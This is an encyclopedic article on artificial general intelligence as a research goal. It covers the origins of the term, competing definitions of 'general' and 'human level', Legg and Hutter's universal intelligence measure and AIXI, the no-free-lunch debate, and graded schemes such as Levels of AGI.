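# Artificial general intelligence as a research goal

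## Where the goal of artificial general intelligence came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can solve problems, or learn to solve them, across many domains at human level or above. Definitions differ on the details, and people disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. Researchers usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which engineers build or train for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. The founders of AI research had this goal of general intelligence in the 1950s, most of their successors gave it up for more tractable work, and a small group of researchers revived it in the 2000s under the name AGI. Large companies now spend heavily to pursue it.

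### Thinking machines

The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months working at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence, including learning, could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Self-improvement was one of their seven research topics. They conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small, but thought the larger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of the machines. They expected a carefully chosen group to make a significant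 advance toward at least one of these goals in a single summer.

That plan does not restrict the goal to one kind of problem, and other founders said explicitly that the goal was broad. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in 1976 that they meant "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". Wang quotes this passage in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, along with similar statements by McCarthy and Minsky.

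Two early attempts at general intelligence, Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, did not reach their original goals (Wang and Goertzel 2012, *Introduction*). Most AI researchers became wary of such ambitious projects, and during the 1970s and 1980s they turned to specific domains and single mental functions such as vision or planning. Wang and Goertzel quote a standard textbook that welcomes the change because researchers now built on existing theories and supported their claims with theorems or experiments. They acknowledge the practical results but think the change fragmented the field, leaving it with many good parts and no way to put them together. They had a stake in this judgment because by 2012 they were leading research on general intelligence.

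Deep Blue is the usual example of what specialisation produced. IBM's chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) pairs it with IBM's Watson, which defeated two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but missed a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier would have got right. To move Watson's technology to insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and have people score new data by hand. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task. On this view, a system's narrowness depends on how much work it takes to adapt it to a new task, however well it performs the old one.

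### The name

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an uncontrollable arms race. He used the term for AI that is at least as fast and as complex as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. He added that such systems need not copy the brain or be "conscious", as long as they could take over jobs like running a mine or planning a battle.

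Gubrud's paper seems not to have helped spread the term. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, two AI researchers, were editing a collection of papers by people who still worked on general systems. They knew their working title, "Real AI", would annoy colleagues, since narrow AI is real too. Goertzel emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he did not love the name and that he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. The existing alternative, "strong AI", seemed to imply that other people's systems were weak, and it already had a separate meaning in philosophy. The new phrase also recalled the g factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel still had doubts about the word "general", because he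 thought no real system would ever be totally general, though some are more general than others.

The collection *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) appeared in 2006 with a copyright date of 2007. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin offer what they call a loose definition of AGI. They say an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created.

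Goertzel and Pennachin's definition requires much more than breadth. A program that could solve ten thousand kinds of problem very well but never learn to solve another would not meet it, nor would one that needed a person to direct each step. Gubrud had required only competence, while Goertzel and Pennachin put self-understanding and self-control first. Like Gubrud, they did not require consciousness, and they gave no test for how much self-understanding is "reasonable".

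They also explained why they avoided the term "human-level intelligence", which some academic workshops had begun to use. People are good at some things and poor at others, so a single human level is hard to define, and even harder to apply to a machine that works quite differently from a person. The serious estimates they had heard for when someone might build an AGI ranged from five or ten years to centuries.

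A community formed around the name. *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013) records an interview in which Goertzel gives much of the credit for this to Bruce Klein, a futurist who organised the first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and paid most of its costs himself. About 40 researchers came. Goertzel discovered there that many AI researchers had general-purpose projects of their own but kept quiet about them for fear of damaging their reputations. Annual conferences began in 2008 at the University of Memphis, and a journal followed in 2009. Goertzel wanted the conferences to be neutral about method. He thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one favoured way of reaching it.

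### What researchers want from it

Part of the motive is scientific. Wang and Goertzel describe one goal of the field as a rigorous understanding of general intelligence and how it depends on a system's internal structure and environment. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson want a theory that covers human and computer intelligence as special cases, explaining what psychologists observe in people and guiding engineers in what to build. They argue that cognitive science once had a similar aim but narrowed to describing how humans think. Engineers cannot tell from such a description which features of human thought any intelligent system would need and which are accidents of human evolution.

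The practical motive is to have one system do the work of many. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research whom Adams and colleagues quote, argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks that people do for pay. Engineers could try to build a special-purpose system for each task, but Nilsson preferred a single educable system with a modest set of built-in abilities, which people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. A common objection is that general-purpose systems do not perform as well as special-purpose ones. Even if this is true, Nilsson's argument holds as long as teaching the general system a new job costs less than building another special-purpose one and the result is good enough to use. In 2005 nobody had a system they could use to measure this.

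Another motive was the hope of faster science and production. Gubrud made the fullest early argument that AGI would bring this about, although he offered it as a warning. A computer that can reason its way through a problem does not tire or take breaks, and it has direct access to fast calculation and databases. Its owners can also copy it, without the twenty years it takes to raise and educate a person. He concluded that merely to reproduce human intelligence is "probably to surpass human capability". He argued that people limit the scale of production more than materials or technology do, so machines that replaced them would lift that limit for both factories and armies. He also expected human-equivalent AI to speed up the development of other technologies. Goertzel was more optimistic. Klein's main interest in life was human immortality, and Goertzel persuaded him that building AGI systems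 to solve the biological problems of ageing was a good way to pursue it. Gubrud and Goertzel had no such machine to study, so they reasoned from what one ought to be able to do.

### Five different aims

Researchers who agree on the name "artificial general intelligence" can be building quite different things. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, sorts their projects by which aspect of human intelligence they try to reproduce. The table follows the scheme in his online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007, last updated February 2026).

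| Aim | Reasoning | Example | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | The brain produces intelligence, so copy the brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of cells in the neocortex | Some biological details may be impossible, or pointless, to copy |
| Behaviour | Intelligence shows in how people act, so make a machine act like a person | ChatGPT | Some human behaviour has psychological or social causes that a machine need not share |
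| Capability | Intelligence is the power to solve problems, so solve practical ones that only people can solve | AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | No set of problems defines intelligence, and specialised solutions lack flexibility |
| Function | Intelligence is a collection of abilities such as reasoning, learning and perception, so build those | Soar, a cognitive architecture (an overall design that joins such abilities in one system) | Existing techniques are hard to make work together |
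| Principle | Intelligence is a form of rationality, so find the general rule and build a system that follows it | AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent | One theory may not cover everything that intelligence involves |

Wang's notation makes the differences easier to see by describing any agent as three sequences: the percepts it receives (P), the internal states it passes through (S) and the actions it takes (A). A machine that copies the brain's structure has to resemble a human in all three, while one that copies behaviour only has to give similar actions for similar percepts, whatever its internal states. The resemblance becomes more abstract further down the table. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, combines a theory of ideal prediction with a theory of ideal decision, and uses almost none of the details of human thought. It is uncomputable, meaning no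 computer could run it exactly, so researchers use it as a definition to approximate.

Wang argues that none of these aims includes the others, and that the best way to pursue one is usually a poor way to pursue the rest. He favors the aim in the last row, defining intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and has built a system called NARS on that principle. The classification is useful even for readers who don't share his preference, because it helps explain why someone who wants a theory of mind and someone who wants to get work done can reasonably disagree about whether a given machine is progress.

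### Today's vocabulary

Most current debate about AGI concerns language models. A language model is a neural network (a program with many numerical settings, which training adjusts) that learns to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts them in response to what happens. Developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding software that lets it use tools and see the results.

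Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores can depend heavily on the harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools during a test. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts agents into unfamiliar environments where they must work out the goal without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark with the standard harness and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Each score therefore reflects both the model and the software used to run it.

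Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far above human level across most domains. The philosopher Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. People often treat AGI and ASI as the same thing, although a system's breadth and level of ability can vary separately. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a superhuman but narrow system, and the first large language models as examples of general but barely articulate ones.

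"Super intelligence" now also has an official meaning in the United States. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) recounts how President Trump argued for the phrase at the United Nations in September 2026. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (Thorne, 2026) points out that the order applies the new term to the same technologies as the old one. The term therefore implies nothing in federal documents about how capable a system is.

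### How companies took up the goal

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name, later co-founded DeepMind, which made AlphaGo and is now part of Google. Its rival OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter and defined it in terms of economically valuable work. Both companies built on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which had advanced quickly since 2012. Wang recalls that in those years several large companies began to label their results as steps towards AGI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, gave the general public access to a system with some ability in many domains.

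The goal then attracted investment. When Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, helped to announce the Stargate computing project in January 2025, he predicted AGI "very, very soon" and said the real goal after it was superintelligence. By October of that year, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft hinged on what would happen if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI*. In September 2026, OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived, but neither defined it. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is also pursuing AGI, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes his remark as evidence that the term is too vague to name any particular technology.

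The term "AGI" came into much wider use than the researchers who had gathered in Bethesda had achieved, and with a different meaning. Wang writes that many people now treat "AGI" and "large language model" as the same thing. The annual AGI conferences still publish work on the other approaches.

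## What "general" means

People who disagree about whether AGI is possible, or already here, often hold machines to different standards of generality. Wang distinguishes four: solving all problems, solving all the problems humans can solve, solving all computable problems, and being able to try to solve any problem that has a representation.

### Four readings

Nobody in the field aims to build a system that solves all problems. Wang calls this reading of "general" naive and writes that critics use it against AGI research, although no AGI project has proposed it. Such a system is also impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever, and a machine that solved all problems would have to solve that one. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel described their aim as a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any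 domain, given proper experience", which is still too strong if taken literally. In 2012 they wrote more carefully that a general-purpose system can apply its intelligence to various environments, though not necessarily all possible ones, and that its solutions need not be correct or optimal.

Under the most widely accepted reading, a system is general if it can solve whatever humans can solve. Wang associates this reading with people who think language models are the right path to AGI. Critics find it too concerned with outward behaviour and too centred on people, since a machine might be intelligent in ways that no person is.

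Researchers who work on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, use "general" to cover a much larger set of problems: all computable problems, meaning those that some program could solve given enough time and memory. This definition is exact, but no real machine could ever meet it.

Wang prefers the reading in which a general system only has to attempt any problem. His system NARS is meant to take on any problem that someone can express to it, using whatever knowledge and time it has, even if its answer is poor. Wang thinks cognitive science supports this view of intelligence, but he reports complaints that nobody has fully formalised it and that the resulting systems do not behave much like people.

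### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned the computable reading into a formula. They condensed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then defined each part of it mathematically.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one. A more capable agent would also keep count of the results, notice if the coins were biased, and change its guess. The agent does not need to understand instructions, because it can learn from the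 reward how well it is doing, much as an animal in training learns from food.

An environment can be anything that a program could simulate, including games of chance. There are infinitely many of these, so Legg and Hutter could not count them all equally. They gave simpler environments more weight. They measured the simplicity of an environment by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high K because no program much shorter than the string itself will do. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

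Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that no single environment can swamp the rest.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but 58 would be marked wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor is part of what people mean by intelligence, so a measure should reward it on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions over a wide range of environments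 but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score lower on their formula than a very simple learner. Deep Blue gets nearly all the available reward in the chess environment but almost none elsewhere, and chess has a small weight. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, the weight would be about 10^−301. The simple learner keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever worked best. It scores higher because it can use basic regularities in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter were unsure how a person would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they thought some machine learning algorithms might score about as well.

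### AIXI

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure. It starts with the weights 2^(−K) as its prior over all the computable environments it might be in. At each step it updates these weights to fit everything it has seen so far, then takes the action with the greatest expected reward across all possible futures.

No computer can do this. To establish that a program is the shortest one for some environment, AIXI would have to determine what every shorter program does, including those that run forever without producing anything. Turing's theorem rules out any general method for telling those apart from programs that are merely slow. Even with all the values of K, the calculation over possible futures would be too large to carry out. Hutter has described a version with limits on computing time and program length, and others have tried to turn the measure into a practical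 test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that this is difficult because the measure is only "asymptotically computable", so a tester can approach the true score in the limit but cannot calculate it exactly.

Legg and Hutter don't consider AIXI's need for unlimited computation a defect in their definition. Wang makes limited resources part of his, which they think is either superfluous, because every real system has limits, or wrong. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. That seems right about how people use the word "intelligent". But an engineer building a general system has to work within those limits, and AIXI gives little guidance on what to do when there isn't enough time to consider everything.

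### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and this can matter a lot. Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments, and a specialist has mastered one of them while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
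| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | 0.244 |

The specialist wins narrowly because it happens to specialise in the simplest environment. Rewriting the programs in a different language, in which A takes three bits and B takes two, changes neither the agents' behaviour nor their rewards. But the specialist's total falls to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at 0.244, so the ranking reverses.

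Mathematicians usually treat the choice of language as minor because a program in one general-purpose language can run in another if a translator comes with it. Switching languages therefore changes K by at most the length of the translator, and a few hundred bits hardly matter for a string whose K is in the millions. The choice matters more for universal intelligence because K is in the exponent, so a difference of a hundred bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching languages could change how agents rank, but they hoped the effect would be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the languages were simple.

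Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly AIXI can perform if the language is poorly chosen. They take any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, and construct a language in which a very short program describes a world that punishes every alternative. Everything goes on as normal while the agent sticks to that behaviour, but once it does anything else, it receives zero reward forever. An AIXI that takes its prior beliefs from this language will stick to the behaviour as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from doing so, and so it never discovers that other behaviour would not have been punished. Judged by an ordinary language, such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest score that any agent could get. A similar construction gives almost the top score to any chosen computable behaviour,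 including doing nothing.

A system that only predicts does not have this problem. If its initial assumptions about a sequence are odd, the next few symbols correct them, and changing the language adds only a limited number of errors. An agent that acts, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes and learns nothing reliable about the ones it avoids.

Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of language. They agree that the languages they use to show this are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural language would be. One researcher tried to find a neutral weighting by asking how easily each language can simulate the others, and proved that the weighting he wanted does not exist. Requiring a short translator to some reference language only raises the question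 of how to choose the reference. The problem remained a decade later, when *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cited the same construction as a case in which AIXI never comes to act optimally. So the formula makes "a wide range of environments" precise, but someone still has to choose the language, and that choice determines which environments matter most.

### No free lunch

Some critics argue that general intelligence is mathematically impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems concern search algorithms, which try candidate solutions one after another and check how good each one is. Wolpert and Macready proved that all such algorithms that never repeat a candidate perform the same on average across every possible problem, counting each problem equally. An algorithm that beats random guessing on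 some problems must therefore do worse than random guessing on others, by the same total amount.

A similar result holds for prediction, where it is easy to check by hand. Suppose a system sees three binary digits and has to predict the fourth, and all sixteen four-digit sequences are equally likely. After 0, 0, 0, the natural guess is another 0, which is right for 0000 and wrong for 0001. Since those two sequences are equally likely, guessing 0 is no better than guessing 1. The same is true after any other three digits, so no prediction rule does better on average than any other.

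The theorems therefore show that no learner can do better than chance without some assumption about which problems it will meet. This result depends on weighting all problems equally in the average. If all sequences really were equally likely, the past would not help predict the future, and not even people could learn anything. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to universal intelligence, because it does not weight environments equally. They allow that some other theorem might limit how well a computable agent can score, but they knew of none. Their reply works, but AIXI's success then depends on assuming that short programs are more likely, and Leike and Hutter showed that this assumption is only as good as the language the programs are written in.

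Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite the theorems and add an argument about resources. A system with finite energy can spend it on learning a few tasks or spread it over many. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the energy available for each goes to zero, so they judge any definition that covers everything computable to be infeasible. This argument would be decisive if every task had to be learned from scratch, but tasks often have a lot in common. Someone who has learned algebra doesn't have to learn to solve each new equation separately. How much tasks overlap is an empirical question that neither the theorems nor the energy argument can settle.

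They also list Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, arguing that strong ability in so many environments would take unlimited resources. But Υ is a scale with no passing threshold, and a finite system can score higher or lower on it. For a version of the measure that discounts distant rewards, Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a table. The table would be impractically large and nobody knows how to fill it in, so the proof is little help in building such an agent.

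### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, had already made the argument about resources more bluntly. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports these remarks and the public reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called LeCun "just plain incorrect".

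LeCun's main example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to search enough possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues develop the point with Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history. They argue that he is good at chess only compared with other people, since programs that are not especially hard to write can beat him easily. They add that some animals are better than people at certain tasks, such as finding their way by echolocation. In an earlier talk reported by Columbia Engineering, LeCun said people fail to notice such limits because they can think only of problems they are able to imagine.

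Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. But he wrote that the architecture of a general system is, in principle, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

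Goldfeder and colleagues answered that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they don't consider obvious, real people have finite memory, time and attention. Under those limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis admits the limits and LeCun admits the achievements, so they agree on most of the facts. Their dispute is largely about which standard should define "general". Hassabis seems to use two. In a 2024 definition quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, he described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which is the human-solvable standard. When he defends the claim that humans are general, he switches to the computable one.

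Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weaker than it sounds. A laptop with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, but a laptop with nothing installed on it is not intelligent. Hassabis's claim is about learning, which requires discovering which program to run, and that is much harder than running a program. Turing's theory does not show that brains can make this discovery for everything computable.

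LeCun's standard has the opposite fault. It requires a general system to handle a good share of all possible problems, which no physical system can do, so the word no longer distinguishes a person from a thermostat. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that consequence and propose replacing generality as the goal with specialised systems that adapt quickly.

The remark about inventing chess is better evidence than the appeal to Turing machines. Evolution did not prepare anyone to design an airliner, so human ability extends far beyond the conditions that shaped it. One can observe this kind of generality without appealing to an idealised computer. But it does not show what fraction of possible problems people can solve, because a list of human achievements includes only problems that people have thought of.

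### A calculator, AlphaZero and a language model

A pocket calculator is narrow by the human-solvable standard, and it would score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure for the same reason as Deep Blue. It seems at first to meet Wang's standard, because it tries every problem it can represent, though it can represent very few. To exclude it, the standard must also require the system to have a rich language or to learn from experience. Wang surely intends both requirements, but the short statement of his reading omits them, which gives some support to the critics who call it vague.

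AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 as a successor to AlphaGo, is harder to classify. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. A network trained on chess can play only chess, but the same training method worked for all three games. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still play well, unlike Deep Blue. AlphaZero falls between them. Nobody would have to program a new strategy, but someone would have to supply the new rules and retrain it. By any of the standards, AlphaZero is more general than Deep Blue, but it is still far from general because it can only play board games.

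For a language model, the answer depends much more on the standard. It does best on Wang's, taken at face value, because it will attempt almost anything a person can put into words. Its range is enormous by the human-solvable standard, but whether it counts as general depends on how well it must perform and how many failures we overlook. Wang warns that when people announce that a system has some ability, they have often demonstrated a single instance of it rather than proficiency across most cases. Nobody knows how a language model would do on the computable standard, because no one can calculate its total reward across all computable environments. Having learned to spot patterns in text, it would earn some reward in simple environments, but most computable environments have nothing to do with what people write about.

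### Were language models already general in 2023?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas, defending the argument now, grants that a language model, like a chess program, trains on one specific task, predicting the next word. But he thinks this task is special, because doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system gains a much broader capacity by mastering it.

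Evidence from humans complicates this claim. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language and reasoning are at least partly separate in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are built differently, with no clean division between the two. They can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly, which widens their range.

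Other veterans of AGI research are unconvinced. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing power on simple queries. In his view, it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Goertzel tried OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026 and found that it did only what he could have done himself, but faster. He values the time it saves him but thinks it lacks a creative spark.

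Neither Bach nor Goertzel denies that language models can work on a very wide range of problems. Bach objects to their inefficiency. Legg and Hutter would dismiss his point about computing power, as they did with the rat, but his point about reading is more serious for them, because their measure rewards agents that learn quickly from little data. François Chollet later put that kind of efficiency at the centre of his definition of intelligence. Goertzel objects to the quality of the models' work, which is a matter of level more than breadth. Hassabis also separates a model's potential range from what it has achieved. In December 2025 he called today's large AI models approximate Turing machines, but at Davos the following month, as Fortune (2026) reported, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

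## What "human level" means

Hassabis's remark that current systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI depends on which humans and which tasks he has in mind. A program that correctly translates one Finnish sentence in ten into English is above the level of the median adult, who knows no Finnish, but far below that of a professional translator.

"Human level" can mean the level of a median adult, an educated adult, someone trained in the task, or a leading expert. It can also mean the level of humanity as a whole, whose combined knowledge far exceeds any individual's. A definition must also specify which abilities to compare, and whether they include using a body. A system that writes good poetry but can't carry a cup of tea lacks an ability that nearly every adult has, though people disagree about whether that is a lack of intelligence. Three proposals since 2023 offer different ways to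 settle these choices.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a scale. Its two axes are performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The examples in the table are the paper's approximate ratings from 2023.

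| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Paying people online to do small tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
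| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet (this would be ASI) |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI" overall because they judged it "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

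The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. Testers would compare a system's English writing, for example, with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes "Competent AGI" harder to reach than it sounds. Unless the list of tasks leaves out specialist work, a Competent system would have to match the median chemist at chemistry, the median lawyer at law and the median Finnish speaker at Finnish, which no single person can do. Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw, which compares it with people in general, not just those who can draw.

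Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, mainly because capabilities are much easier to measure than thought or understanding and matter more for a system's effects on the world. Scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious, so a definition that required consciousness would be unusable. Language models had also succeeded without learning the way people do, which suggested that AGI need not imitate the brain. The drawback is that a correct answer doesn't show whether the system worked it out or had seen it before. To partly address this, they require a general system to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, and they want testers to keep adding new tasks.

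"Levels of AGI" does not require an AGI to have a body. It treats physical skills as making a system more general, but a system without any could still be an AGI. It rates autonomy on a separate scale, so a system with a high AGI level does not necessarily act on its own.

The levels help explain some of the arguments about whether AGI has arrived. Morris and colleagues place the standard that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used in 2023 at "Emerging", Legg's own definition at "Competent", and OpenAI's at "Exceptional". People who use different definitions can therefore agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

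But nobody can yet use the levels to rate a system precisely, because Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adopt a graded scale of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the original scheme treats every system as either narrow or general. The original table supports their objection, since it puts AlphaZero, which mastered three board games, in the same column as AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins.

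### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each of them. The paper explicitly states that the standard is not the combined knowledge of all such adults.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory over many decades by giving people large collections of tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total score.

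| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
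| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's largest gains came in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model could store new information from one day to the next, and neither earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. Both models also scored low on speed. They got full marks for speed in reading, writing and arithmetic, but none on the other seven speed tests, many of which involve reacting to sounds or images or moving a pointer.

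Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. They could have included both, since the theory of human intelligence also covers physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the definition. The list includes smell, touch and physical coordination.

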